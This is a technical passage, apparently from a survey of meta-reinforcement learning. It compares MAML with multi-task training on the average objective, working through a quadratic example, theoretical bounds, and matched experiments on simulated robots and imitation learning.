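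Take two equally likely tasks with a single parameter and losses $\tfrac12 q(\theta-\theta_i)^2$. Task A is steep, with $q=1.8$ and its optimum at 0. Task B is shallow, with $q=0.2$ and its optimum at 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, a step removes 90% of the error on A and 10% of the error on B. The average objective gives the tasks weights of 1.8 and 0.2 and starts at 0.1. MAML gives them weights of $1.8\times0.1^2=0.018$ and $0.2\times0.9^2=0.162$ and starts at 0.9. The mean loss over the two tasks then develops as follows:

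| Gradient steps on each task | Average objective (start 0.1) | MAML (start 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.365 |
| 1 | 0.0329 | 0.0041 |
| 5 | 0.0141 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 |
| 50 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |

Before adaptation, the average objective's loss is about eight times lower than MAML's. After one step MAML's loss is about eight times lower, and after five steps it is 81 times lower. It stays lower from then on, but after 50 steps both losses are so close to zero that the difference has no practical importance. Each of these tasks has a single minimum that gradient descent always finds. In reinforcement learning a policy can get stuck, so an early difference may not fade in this way.

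MAML's starting point depends on the step size and the number of inner steps used in training. With $\alpha=0.05$ a step changes little, and MAML starts at 0.116, close to the minimum of the average objective. With $\alpha=1$ the two points are identical. A step on A overshoots the optimum and leaves 80% of the error on the other side, and a step on B also leaves 80%, so both losses shrink by the same factor and their relative weights stay the same. With $K$ steps the weight of a task is $q(1-\alpha q)^{2K}$, so at $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=5$ task A has practically no weight and MAML starts at B's optimum. If adaptation uses a different step size or number of steps from training, MAML's starting point is no longer the best one.

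The expansion is accurate only for small $\alpha$. In this example, at $\alpha=0.5$, it predicts a negative loss on A after one step, which is impossible for a squared error.

### Equal curvature and an extra parameter

If every task has the same curvature, the factors $I-\alpha Q$ cancel out of MAML's formula. MAML and the average objective then give the same initialisation, the plain mean of the task optima, so MAML's extra computation gains nothing. This holds however far apart the optima are. A wide spread makes adaptation more valuable, but it doesn't by itself make MAML's initialisation better than the average objective's.

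*When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot* (Arnold, Iqbal and Sha, 2019) studies the model $\hat y=cx$ on tasks that share an input distribution but have different correct slopes $\theta_i$, with mean zero. MAML's solution is $c=0$, the mean of the slopes, which also minimises the average objective. One step from there covers only a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance to the correct slope. The paper describes this as a failure of meta-learning, although the model could solve every task with more steps.

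They then write the slope as a product of two parameters, $\hat y=abx$. The model can represent the same functions as before, but MAML now finds a much better start, such as $a=1/\sqrt\alpha$ and $b=0$. From this point, a gradient step leaves $a$ unchanged, because the gradient with respect to $a$ is proportional to $b$. The step moves $b$ to $\sqrt\alpha\,\theta_i$, so the product $ab$ equals $\theta_i$ and every task is solved exactly in one step.

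Minimising the average loss reaches this solution only by luck. Because the slopes average to zero, every point with $ab=0$ gives the same lowest average loss. At one of these points, $a=b=0$, the gradient of every task is zero and the model cannot adapt. If $b=0$ and $a$ is nonzero, one step covers a fraction $\alpha a^2$ of the distance to the correct slope, which is 10% when $\alpha=0.1$ and $a=1$. MAML learns a value of $a$ that makes this fraction 100%, which amounts to learning the right step size for $b$. The spread of the slopes and the curvature in terms of $c$ are unchanged, so whether MAML helps also depends on how the model is parameterised.

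This may matter in neural networks, where layers multiply one another in the same way. Arnold and colleagues added two linear layers to convolutional networks, which does not change the set of functions a network can represent. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small photographs, accuracy at telling five classes apart after five examples of each rose from 70.9% to 74.4% for a network with four convolutional layers, but only from 71.3% to 71.9% for one with six. Their explanation is that the upper layers of a deep network learn to transform the gradients of the lower layers, much as a separate optimiser would. These experiments compare MAML on different networks, so they do not show how well the average objective would have done on the deeper ones.

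### Which mixtures of tasks favour MAML

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, use the regression formulas to ask when MAML's advantage is large. They call a task hard if gradient descent converges slowly on it, which in regression means its loss has low curvature. Their tasks are an equal mixture of easy ones with curvature $\rho_E$ and hard ones with curvature $\rho_H$. The optima of the easy tasks scatter around one centre and those of the hard tasks around another, at a distance of $R$ per dimension. The hard optima have variance $r_H$.

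With $\alpha=1/\rho_E$ and plenty of adaptation data, one step solves an easy task from any starting point. MAML can therefore ignore the easy tasks and start in the middle of the hard ones, where the remaining loss depends on their spread $r_H$. The average objective starts near the easy tasks, because their loss is steeper. Its remaining loss on the hard tasks depends on $r_H+R^2$. Dividing one by the other gives the result of Collins and colleagues for the loss after one step, measured above the lowest possible loss on each task:

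$$\frac{\text{average objective}}{\text{MAML}}\approx1+\frac{R^2}{r_H}$$

So MAML gains most when the hard tasks resemble one another and lie far from the easy ones. Collins and colleagues simulated mixtures with $R^2/r_H$ equal to 0.5 and 10, for which the formula gives ratios of 1.5 and 11, and found a large advantage for MAML only in the second case. Other theorists had argued that gradient-based meta-learning works only if all the optima are close together. Collins and colleagues point out that the average objective also does well in that case, and that MAML doesn't need the easy tasks to be close to one another or to the hard ones.

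MAML's advantage shrinks if the tasks differ too much in hardness, because a very flat loss is low everywhere and starting near its optimum gains little. Suppose the curvature of task B in the worked example falls from 0.2 to 0.01. MAML's start moves from 0.9 to 0.35, and after one step the loss from the average objective's start is only 1.5 times MAML's, compared with 8.1 times before.

The formula also requires a lot of adaptation data. If $d$ is the number of parameters and $m$ the number of samples in the inner step, Collins and colleagues need

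$$\frac{\rho_H}{\rho_E}\Big(1-\frac{\rho_H}{\rho_E}\Big)^2\gg\frac dm$$

The left side is at most 4/27, or about 0.15, which it reaches when the easy tasks are three times as steep as the hard ones. For it to be even ten times the right side, there must be at least 68 samples per parameter. With fewer samples, the inner step is noisy and can't solve the easy tasks from every starting point, so MAML has to start nearer to them. Collins and colleagues note that $d$ can stand for an effective dimension, which may be much smaller than the number of parameters if the inputs vary mainly in a few directions. The condition is still demanding for a method used mainly to learn from a few examples.

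The results for neural networks are weaker. They cover two regression tasks for a network with one trainable layer, in a region near both optima where each loss is convex. At a stationary point of the average objective, the two tasks' gradients cancel, so they have equal length. At a stationary point of MAML's objective, the harder task has the shorter gradient, provided that the tasks differ enough in hardness and ignoring terms of order $\alpha^2$. MAML therefore favours the harder task here too. In a small simulation with a single neuron and four tasks, MAML and multi-task training reached the same solution when all tasks were equally hard. When one task was harder, MAML's solution moved towards it.

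Collins and colleagues also tested the idea on images from Omniglot. Easy tasks required distinguishing five characters from five different alphabets, and hard tasks required distinguishing five from the same alphabet. When the hard tasks came from ten alphabets, five for training and five for testing, MAML reached 81.2% accuracy on new hard tasks. When they came from only two, Sanskrit for training and Bengali for testing, it reached 95.4%. Models trained on the average objective stayed below 50% in both cases, even with ten examples per character instead of one. MAML's higher accuracy with two alphabets is consistent with the prediction that similar hard tasks help, although the test alphabets also changed.

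The size of the gap is probably due less to curvature than to label shuffling, which is usual in such tasks and means that no single classifier can work for all of them.

A second image experiment, on photographs from the FS-CIFAR100 benchmark, varied the share of hard tasks in training. A hard task was to tell 20 classes apart after one example of each, and an easy task was to tell two classes apart after ten examples of each. When 99% of the training tasks were hard, MAML scored 21.7% on new hard tasks and the average objective scored 9.5%. When 1% were hard, the scores were 11.8% and 8.2%. A practitioner who wants MAML to help with rare, hard tasks may therefore have to include more of them in training than occur naturally.

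### What limited data takes away

All of these gains are reductions in modelling error, and they assume that training finds the best starting point. Gao and Sener weigh them against MAML's larger optimisation error. In the worked example, the loss after one adaptation step is 0.0329 from the best solution of the average objective and 0.0041 from the best solution of MAML's objective. MAML is worth using if its additional optimisation error is smaller than the difference, 0.0288.

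In linear regression, training reduces to solving a set of equations, so the only optimisation error comes from having too few samples. Gao and Sener prove that, with $M$ training tasks of $2N$ observations each, the distance between the estimated starting point and the ideal one is at most a term proportional to $1/\sqrt M$ plus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ for both methods. MAML's constants are larger, however, as long as the inner step is not much longer than $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is an upper limit on the curvature. This is partly because MAML uses half of the observations for the inner step, and partly because errors in that step carry over into the outer problem, which can multiply part of the bound by up to $(1+3\alpha\beta)^2$, or 16 when $\alpha\beta=1$.

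MAML's objective is also flatter, which makes its minimum harder to locate. In the worked example, the average objective has a curvature of 1 and MAML's has a curvature of 0.09, so the same gradient noise moves MAML's estimate 11 times as far. But an error of a given size also raises the loss less on a flatter objective. An error of 0.1 in MAML's starting point raises its loss after adaptation by 0.00045, while the same error under the average objective raises the loss before adaptation by 0.005. Bounds on the distance between starting points therefore overstate how much scarce data harms MAML.

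Gao and Sener measured the loss itself in simulations with one parameter. They drew each task's optimum uniformly between 0 and 2 and set its curvature equal to that optimum, so tasks with larger optima were also steeper. With unlimited data and $\alpha=0.5$, minimising the average objective would give a starting point of 1.33, and MAML would give 0.8. For many values of $M$ and $N$, they generated a collection of training sets, calculated both starting points from each, and recorded how often MAML's had the lower expected loss.

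With very large $M$ and $N$, MAML almost always had the lower loss after one step of adaptation, and the average objective almost always had the lower loss before it. With few tasks and few samples, the average objective often had the lower loss after adaptation too. In the extreme case of a single training task, both methods estimate that task's optimum, and MAML's estimate is noisier. Gao and Sener found similar results with more parameters and conclude that the average objective is the better choice for small data sets in this setting, unless the geometry of the tasks strongly favours MAML.

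They also analysed general losses, like those of neural networks. Their theorems limit the sum of squared gradient lengths over $T_{tr}$ updates in meta-training and $T_{te}$ updates on a new task. For the average objective the limit is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12(\Delta+\Lambda)\,(C_{tr}T_{tr}+C_{te}T_{te})}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the highest possible loss, $\Lambda$ is the modelling error, and the constants $C_{tr}$ and $C_{te}$ grow with the noise in the gradients and the roughness of the losses. When $T_{tr}$ is large, one more update on the new task adds little to this bound. Gao and Sener infer from this that meta-training on the average objective brings the model closer to a stationary point of the new task. The inference is reasonable but not strict, since a bound on a sum does not show that its last term is small.

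MAML's bound has the same form as the average objective's, but with a different modelling error, a larger $C_{tr}$ and two additional terms, one of them for the bias from the sampled inner step. If both methods have the same modelling error, the average objective has the lower bound, but Gao and Sener expect MAML to do better if its modelling error is much smaller.

The bounds allow MAML a smaller advantage than this suggests. The modelling error lies between 0 and $\Delta$, so removing all of it can at most halve the factor $\Delta+\Lambda$, while $C_{tr}$ is at least eight times as large for MAML. MAML's bound can only be lower if the term for the new task, $C_{te}T_{te}$, is more than six times the average objective's $C_{tr}T_{tr}$. That describes long fine-tuning after short meta-training, the opposite of what MAML is for. These are upper bounds with loose constants, so they don't show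 that MAML does worse in practice. But the general theorems add little to the theoretical evidence for MAML's advantage, which comes from regression.

### Very wide networks

*Bridging Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning* (Wang, Zhao and Li, 2021) proves a theorem that directly compares the predictions of multi-task training with those of ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), a simplified MAML whose inner loop adapts only the last layer of the network. The multi-task network has a separate last layer, or head, for each training task and shares all its other layers across tasks. On a new task, both methods keep the shared layers fixed and train a new head on the labelled examples.

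In this setting, multi-task training optimises the shared layers and all the heads together. Gradient-based meta-learning optimises the shared layers, and an inner loop fits the heads for each candidate version of those layers. If the inner loop found the best heads exactly, both objectives would have the same minimum. They differ because the inner loop stops early or includes a penalty that keeps the heads small.

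Wang and colleagues prove that the two methods also make similar predictions after training. For very wide networks with $L$ layers, the average difference between their predictions on any new task is at most of order

$$\lambda\tau+\frac1L+\epsilon$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size of the inner loop, $\tau$ the number of inner steps, and $\epsilon$ an error that shrinks as the network becomes wider. The proof relies on the fact that the parameters of a very wide network barely move during training. The network then behaves like a linear model, and its predictions follow from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. Each training method has its own kernel, and Wang and colleagues show that the two kernels lead to nearly the same predictions in deep networks. They confirmed the trend by calculating both kernels for small synthetic regression tasks. The difference shrank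 as the network became deeper and as $\lambda\tau$ became smaller.

They estimate that $\lambda\tau$ is between 0.01 and 0.5 in practice and that leading networks have at least 12 layers, so they regard the bound as small. But the bound is stated only up to a constant that depends on the number of tasks and examples. It is also tightest when $\lambda\tau$ is close to zero and the inner loop hardly changes the heads, so it is least informative when adaptation has the most effect. The theorem covers very wide networks, whose parameters barely move during training, so it leaves out much of what ordinary networks learn.

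Giving each task its own head also removes most of the ambiguity that makes a single set of parameters fail, so the result does not apply to a robot policy that must act without a task label. Image classification experiments in a setting much like the theorem's do agree with it. On MiniImagenet with five examples per class, multi-task training reached 77.72%, while MetaOptNet, a gradient-based meta-learning method that also adapts only the last layer, reached 78.63%. With one example per class the gap was wider, at 59.84% for multi-task training and 62.64% for MetaOptNet. Training took 3.7 GPU hours for the multi-task network and 85.6 for MetaOptNet.

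### How long a head start can last

The regression and wide-network settings don't involve exploration, which is often the hardest part of learning a new task in reinforcement learning. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, study how much any form of pretraining can help there. They draw training and test environments from the same distribution and let the agent practise in the test environment for $K$ episodes. They measure its regret, the total reward it loses over those episodes compared with the best policy for that environment.

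If the agent cannot practise in the test environment, even unlimited pretraining may not be enough. Ye and colleagues construct sets of environments with opposite best actions, like the cheetah that must run forwards or backwards. In some of these sets, every policy falls short of the best one for each environment by at least half of the highest possible reward on average. The agent can still learn the policy with the highest average return, and Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that does so. The number of training environments it needs grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ for an accuracy of $\epsilon$, as in supervised learning. However, that policy may perform poorly when the tasks are ambiguous.

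When an agent can practise in a new environment, the value of pretraining depends on the amount of practice, $K$. The most that pretraining can teach the agent about future environments is their exact distribution. Ye and colleagues prove that, for some sets of environments, even this knowledge cannot reduce regret below one sixteenth of its value without that knowledge, once $K$ is large enough. They suspect that the true limit is much closer to no reduction at all. The agent's prior knowledge is fixed, but the precision it needs keeps growing, so almost all of its information eventually comes from practice.

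For a fixed $K$ the benefit can be large. Without pretraining, the standard bound on regret grows as $\sqrt{SAHK}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. The algorithm of Ye and colleagues first collects a set of policies that includes a good one for nearly every environment. In the test environment it tries them in turn, starting with the one with the highest expected return, and drops any that performs worse than expected. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{CK}$, ignoring logarithms, where $C$ is the smallest number of environments whose total probability is at least $1 - 1/\sqrt K$.

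With 1,000 states, 10 actions and episodes of 100 steps, $SAH$ is one million. If $C$ is 50, the bound with pretraining is about 140 times lower. Ye and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than $\sqrt{CK}$ on every distribution. Pretraining therefore helps most when a few environments account for most of what the agent will meet and the agent has little time to practise.

These limits apply to both MAML and the average objective, since each reduces the task distribution to a single starting point. They support the pattern in the worked example, where any advantage of one start over another matters less as practice continues. But the theorem about large $K$ covers specially constructed sets of environments with few states, and the algorithm that achieves the low regret stores many policies and chooses between them, which neither objective does.

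### A law for the adaptation gap

Leclerc, Miller and Brawand (2026), in *When Does Adaptation Win?*, look for a rule for deciding when adapting with a few gradient steps is worthwhile. Their application is the calibration of quantum computers, which compute by applying operations called gates to quantum bits, or qubits. A gate consists of precisely shaped control pulses, and the best shape depends on the noise in each device. Each noise level is a task, and the loss is one minus the fidelity, which measures how closely the gate matches the ideal one.

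Leclerc and colleagues derive a lower limit on $G_K$, the average adaptation gap after $K$ gradient steps:

$$G_K\ge c\,\sigma^2\big(1-e^{-\beta K}\big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise levels across tasks, $c$ is a constant of the system, and $\beta$ is now the step size multiplied by a measure of how steep the loss is near its optimum. Near the optimum, each step removes at least a fixed share of the excess loss, so the total gain approaches the initial excess loss exponentially. If each task's optimum shifts in proportion to its noise level, and the loss is roughly quadratic, the average initial excess is proportional to $\sigma^2$. Adaptation therefore helps little if the tasks are nearly alike, and 95% of the possible gain arrives within $3/\beta$ steps.

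The first test simulated a single-qubit gate that flips a bit. A policy trained with first-order MAML was tested at noise about 1.1 times the training level, and ten gradient steps raised the fidelity from 0.959 to 0.960. The policy receives the noise rates as inputs, so it can choose suitable pulses before any gradient step, which leaves little for adaptation to correct. In a separate test within the training range, the exponential curve fitted the measured gap almost perfectly, but its ceiling was only 0.0013.

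A test on a two-qubit gate raised the noise to ten times the training level, to imitate a device far out of calibration. Ten gradient steps raised the fidelity from 54.2% to 95.7%, and the gap again followed the predicted curve, with $\beta=0.333$. In a further test, which varied the coupling strength between the two qubits by a factor of nine, fidelity rose from 41% to about 99% in 30 steps. These results are good evidence that adaptation matters when conditions change a lot. The law is a local result that assumes the start is close enough to the optimum, so the theorem does not guarantee the good fit at ten times the noise.

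We cannot tell from the law whether MAML gives a better start than multi-task training, because the law only compares the same starting point before and after adaptation. A large gap can simply reflect a weak start, as in the earlier example of agents with returns of 10 and 45. Leclerc and colleagues also found that the gap followed the same exponential curve without meta-learning. They used a classical control problem in which the mass of a weight on a spring varied between tasks, and started from the best controller for the average mass.

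The part of the law that makes the gain proportional to $\sigma^2$ also assumes that all tasks have about the same curvature. In the regression formulas, the average objective and MAML give the same starting point when the curvatures are equal, so the whole law can hold where MAML has no advantage.

Leclerc and colleagues compared MAML's starting point with one other on the single-qubit gate. The other start reached a fidelity of 0.881 before adaptation and 0.935 after ten steps, while MAML's reached 0.959 and 0.960. But they trained the other start on a single task with the mean noise level, whereas the average objective uses the whole range of tasks. These give different starts even in the worked example, where a single task with the mean curvature of 1 and the mean optimum of 0.5 would put the start at 0.5, while the average objective puts it at 0.1. Training on one noise level, unlike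 training on the average objective, also can't teach a model how to use the noise rates it receives as inputs. MAML's lead on this gate may therefore come from training on varied tasks rather than from optimising for performance after adaptation.

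## Matched comparisons on simulated robots

In the quantum-gate experiment, MAML's initialisation and the one it was compared with differed in both training tasks and objective, so the experiment could not separate the effects of the two. A matched comparison changes only the objective. Both policies use the same tasks, network, reinforcement-learning algorithm and number of simulator steps, and adapt with the same amount of test data. Any difference larger than the noise between runs must come from the objective. Simulated robots suit this design because researchers can create as many tasks and episodes as they need. However, few of the experiments are fully matched. Most also use variations of one task, such as a new target speed for the same robot, so they are poor evidence about learning a new kind of task.

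### The 2017 experiments

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on three simulated bodies. The simplest is a point that must reach a goal somewhere in a unit square. It observes its own position but not the goal, and its reward is the negative squared distance between the two. The others are a two-legged cheetah and a four-legged ant. In one set of tasks they must run forwards or backwards, and in another they must match a target speed, drawn from 0 to 2 for the cheetah and from 0 to 3 for the ant.

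Finn and colleagues compared MAML with three baselines, whose step sizes they tuned by hand for each set of tasks. The first was a policy pretrained on all the tasks together and then fine-tuned on the test task, which amounts to optimising the average objective and then running ordinary policy gradients. The second started learning each test task from random parameters. The third, an oracle, received the goal, direction or speed as an input.

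They give MAML's exact returns for two of the problems:

| Updates on the test task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, random goal | −40.41 | −11.68 | −3.33 | −3.23 |
| Cheetah, forwards or backwards | −50.69 | 293.19 | 313.48 | 315.65 |

On the cheetah, the first of three updates produced 94% of the total improvement and needed only 20 episodes. On both the cheetah and the ant, MAML's initialisation was much better than the pretrained and random ones.

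The pretrained policy was sometimes worse than the random one. This probably happened in the direction tasks, because on the target speeds the random policy did so badly that Finn and colleagues left it off their graphs. Task ambiguity is a likely cause, because pretraining doesn't teach a policy to run if it can't observe the direction. Pretraining may also make the policy's actions less random, so that it moves less than a random policy on the test task and its episodes contain little movement for an update to reinforce.

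Finn and colleagues explain the weak pretraining results in a similar way. In their problems the same input calls for different outputs in different tasks, so a pretrained network learns the average output. The effect shows up in a curve-fitting experiment where each task is a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network sees five points on it. After one gradient step on those points, the mean squared error was 2.41 for the pretrained network and 0.67 for MAML. After ten steps the errors were 2.19 and 0.35, so further steps hardly helped the pretrained network.

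These experiments are good evidence that MAML helps when tasks conflict, but weaker evidence against multi-task training in general, because Finn and colleagues do not report how much experience the pretrained policies had. They also evaluated the MAML policy with the best average return during training, which slightly favours MAML. Fakoor, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) add in *Meta-Q-Learning* that the experiments did not explicitly separate test tasks from training tasks. The direction problem has only two tasks, so the agent practised both in meta-training and then only had to find out which one it faced.

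### Updates that lower the return

Averages over many tasks can hide tasks where adaptation hurts performance. Deleu and Bengio (2018), in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, repeated the cheetah and ant experiments and plotted the return at each target speed before and after one update. The update helped at most speeds, including speeds outside the training range. But it clearly lowered the return for cheetah targets between 0.6 and 1.1 and ant targets between 0.6 and 1.6, where the starting policy already performed best. They call this negative adaptation.

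A simplified model of the cheetah shows why MAML's objective permits negative adaptation. Suppose the policy runs at a steady speed of 1 before adaptation and the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the actual and target speeds, so its slope is the same for near and distant targets. A gradient step therefore raises or lowers the speed by about the same amount for every target. The best amount is 0.5, which gives speeds of 0.5 and 1.5 and cuts the average error from 0.5 to 0.25. But for targets between 0.75 and 1.25, a quarter of the range, adaptation moves the cheetah's speed further from the target. In this model, negative adaptation is part of the best solution to the post-adaptation objective, so more meta-training would not remove it. The band of targets where Deleu and Bengio measured negative adaptation on the cheetah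 is also a quarter of the range, but slightly lower.

There was no severe negative adaptation in the direction tasks, but the cheetah's starting policy was much better at running backwards than forwards. One update improved it a lot on the forward task and very little on the backward one. The ant's starting policy did not favour either direction.

Deleu and Bengio suggest adding a constraint to the objective, so that adaptation must improve the return on most tasks with high probability. In early experiments, the constraint did not significantly reduce the problem. An engineer could instead run both policies on the new task and keep the better one, but that takes more episodes. On a physical robot, a bad update could also cause damage before anyone noticed.

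*Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested MAML on a simulated humanoid that must run in a given direction. The update worsened performance on many of the tasks that MAML had neglected during training. The paper's own method, Meta-ADR, reached slightly better final returns but did not fix this. Deleu and Bengio instead found losses on tasks where the starting policy was already good. The average return after adaptation does not show either kind of loss.

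### Equal simulator budgets

Gao and Sener designed the most direct test of the two objectives. Four of their eight environments use running robots: a cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker with varying physics, and the same walker with varying target speeds. The other four come from Meta-World. In each environment they compared MAML with the average objective (DRS) twice, once using PPO and once using TRPO, with ProMP as the PPO version of MAML.

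Because MAML needs two batches of episodes for each update, DRS made twice as many updates: 2,000 against 1,000 on the running robots, and 20,000 against 10,000 on Meta-World. Given the batch sizes, each run took 320 million simulator steps on the running robots and 600 million on Meta-World. Every run was repeated with five random seeds.

At 21 checkpoints during meta-training, they drew 1,000 test tasks, adapted each policy with up to five updates and recorded the average return after each one. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages with unequal variances, to estimate the probability that DRS was better.

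| Environment | What differs between tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper and walker, random physics | mass, inertia, damping, friction | DRS better throughout meta-training |
| Walker, random target speed | reward | DRS better or comparable |
| ML1-Push and ML1-Reach | positions of objects and goals | DRS better or comparable |
| Cheetah, random target speed | reward | MAML better with more training data, after at least one update |
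| ML10 | skill and positions | MAML better with more training data, after at least one update |
| ML45 | skill and positions | the lead alternates as training data increase |

DRS was thus at least as good in five of the eight environments. Where only the rewards varied, DRS often led early, and the gap usually shrank as meta-training continued. This fits the idea that MAML has a larger optimisation error, which falls with more data. But even among the running robots, MAML overtook DRS only on the cheetah, although the budget was four times the 80 million steps that the average objective would need for 500 updates of the 2017 size.

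Task ambiguity explains part of the pattern. If the hopper's mass and friction vary, one cautious way of hopping may suit nearly all the bodies, which leaves little for MAML to gain. No single speed suits a cheetah with random target speeds. But MAML had no clear lead on the walker, which also had random target speeds, so ambiguity alone does not predict which method does better. Gao and Sener suggest instead that a useful starting point is harder to learn with MAML when the physics changes between tasks.

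The Meta-World results are less certain than the table implies. Gao and Sener say that the errors on ML45, and on ML10 with PPO, were generally too large to tell firmly which method was better after one update. They suspect that the wide range of skills makes training on ML45 noisier, which would explain why the leading method changes. Each pair of methods is also compared at 126 combinations of checkpoint and update count in each environment, so one method may seem better in a small group of these by chance.

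In most environments, MAML performed better relative to DRS with TRPO than with PPO. Gao and Sener attribute this to how the two algorithms limit each update. TRPO strictly enforces a maximum change in the policy, while ProMP, the PPO-based version of MAML, only penalises large changes, so an update can still be too large. A strict limit protects more against noisy gradients, and MAML's gradients are usually noisier than those of DRS.

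The test-time settings may also explain some of MAML's better showing with TRPO. The MAML policies used the inner step size from their own meta-training, which Gao and Sener had chosen by grid search. For DRS with PPO, they reused the learning rate from training, a choice they call a heuristic. For DRS with TRPO, they set the step size to zero, so the policy did not change. The TRPO comparison is therefore between MAML after up to five updates and the zero-shot performance of DRS.

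This makes DRS's ties and wins with TRPO more impressive, since it achieved them without adapting. But it weakens MAML's TRPO wins on the cheetah and ML10 as evidence about the starting points, because nobody tested how fast the DRS policies could learn with a well-chosen step size. With PPO, DRS did adapt, and MAML still overtook it on the cheetah. That is MAML's firmest win in these experiments, although a tuned step size might have helped DRS there too.

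### Memory instead of gradient steps

Both tests used policies that see only the current state, which can therefore adapt to an unknown target speed only by changing their parameters. A policy with memory can try a speed, observe the reward and adjust within the same episode. The average objective encourages this because the return includes reward earned after the policy has worked out the task.

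Fakoor and colleagues tested how much this matters using TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can learn from episodes collected by earlier policies. They trained it to maximise average return over all the training tasks, once with only the current state as input and once with an added context variable. This variable is the hidden state of a small recurrent network that takes the past states, actions and rewards as input.

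TD3 failed to learn in four standard environments without the context. When the context was added and everything else was left unchanged, TD3 reached returns on unseen test tasks comparable to those of PEARL, without any gradient steps at test time. The objective was the same in both cases, so the context must have supplied the adaptation. Plain multi-task policies therefore fail on these benchmarks largely because they have no way to identify the task.

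The comparison with MAML is less controlled, because TD3 with context differs from MAML in its objective, memory and underlying algorithm. Fakoor and colleagues took MAML's and PEARL's results from published training logs, in which MAML and ProMP trained for about 100 million steps and still performed well below the methods that reuse old data. Rakelly and colleagues had already reported that PEARL, which also reuses old data, needed 20 to 100 times less experience than earlier methods. None of these experiments trained MAML on a policy with the same context, so they don't show whether the post-adaptation objective improves performance once the policy has memory.

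Finn and colleagues had tested a different kind of context vector, with poor results. They added free parameters to the network's input and updated only those by gradient steps. On the cheetah that runs forwards or backwards, the return was −40.49 before adaptation and −42.50 after three updates. Their vector held no record of past rewards, so this result is not evidence against the context in Meta-Q-Learning.

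The full Meta-Q-Learning method, MQL, adds gradient steps at test time to TD3 with context. It collects 200 time steps on the new task and updates the policy on them, with a penalty for moving far from the starting parameters. It then makes further updates on the data stored from meta-training, up to 100 times as many as on the new data. A simple classifier estimates how closely each stored step resembles the new task, and MQL gives the similar steps more weight. MQL also automatically makes the penalty stronger when the new task is less like the old ones.

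In four of six environments, MQL matched or beat MAML, ProMP, RL² and PEARL. The exceptions were the walker with random physics and the ant that must reach a goal. When Fakoor and colleagues removed the gradient steps, returns fell on the cheetah and ant tasks that involve running forwards or backwards. Removing them made little difference on the walker, because the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks and the context alone was enough.

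"Meta-Q-Learning" also trained the cheetah on speeds from 0 to 1.5 and tested it on speeds from 2.5 to 3. Both methods did much worse than usual, but MQL beat TD3 with context by a large margin. The gap was smaller when both got 800 time steps from a single long episode. Memory is therefore a good substitute for gradient steps when the test tasks resemble the training tasks, and a worse one when they don't. In both tests, MQL's gradient steps started from parameters trained on the average objective.

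Fakoor and colleagues also conclude that if a standard algorithm with a simple memory can match specialised methods, the training and test tasks are probably very similar, and the benchmarks may be too easy to show differences between the methods. This criticism applies to Gao and Sener's running robots too, since their training and test tasks come from the same distribution, but it applies less to ML10 and ML45.

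### Learning the physics instead of a starting policy

Multi-task training can also share a model of the environment instead of a policy. Landolfi, Thomas and Ma (2019), in *A Model-based Approach for Sample-efficient Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the tasks have different rewards but the same physics, as when one robot must run at different speeds. Their method trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. For each new task, it starts a fresh policy and trains it in this learned simulator before running it in the real environment.

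Landolfi and colleagues compared their method with MAML on eight sets of tasks for the cheetah, the ant and a humanoid, and it beat MAML on all eight. It used 0.4 million training samples, while MAML used 80 million by their count. The gap is probably larger, because their count for MAML covers only one of the two batches in each update. On some tasks their method beat even the oracle policy before collecting any data on the test task. The oracle is a single network that has to cover every task, whereas their method trains a separate policy for each.

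However, the method can train a policy in the learned simulator only if it knows the new task's reward function, whereas MAML has to work out the task by trial and error. The two methods therefore solve different problems, and the experiment does not test the average objective against the post-adaptation objective. It does show how much data MAML needs when the tasks share the same physics and the goal is known. Landolfi and colleagues add that training each policy from scratch avoids MAML's need for a single starting point close to good behaviour on every task.

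The advantage depends on the physics staying the same. When one of the ant's legs was disabled after normal training, its return fell to about 400, compared with about 1,000 for the intact ant. When the test speeds were the negatives of the training speeds, the method still beat MAML, because running backwards uses the same body and physics. Practising in the learned simulator takes a lot of computation, but by the paper's rough measurements, training as a whole was still faster than MAML's.

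### Adapting from demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, two starting points may perform differently because they lead to different training data as well as different learning speeds. Imitation learning avoids this problem because an expert supplies the data. Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues trained policies to copy an expert's actions after seeing between 1 and 50 recorded episodes (*Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation*, 2023).

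The comparison used 154 variants of three simulated robots: 37 of the hopper, 53 of the cheetah and 64 of the walker. Each variant changes the mass or length of a limb, the range of a joint, or the friction with the floor. The data for each variant are 100 episodes from an expert policy trained on it. Each test held out one of the four kinds of change. For example, a policy might train on changes in mass, joints and friction, then adapt to a robot with longer legs. This is harder than adapting to a new value of a quantity that varied in training, though the type of robot and its basic task stay the same.

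First-order MAML and a multi-task policy form a matched pair. They used the same training data and network, and adapted in the same way, with 20 passes through the demonstrations. A third method used reinforcement learning to train a policy on only the standard robot, not its variants, then fine-tuned it on the demonstrations. Patacchiola and colleagues call this method "Fine-Tuning", although all three fine-tune at test time.

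With one demonstration, the multi-task policy did about as well as MAML or slightly better. With 25 or 50 demonstrations, it was the best method of all. MAML's advantage over the policy trained on the standard robot was clear only when data were scarce:

| Average error on the expert's actions | Hopper: standard robot | Hopper: MAML | Walker: standard robot | Walker: MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
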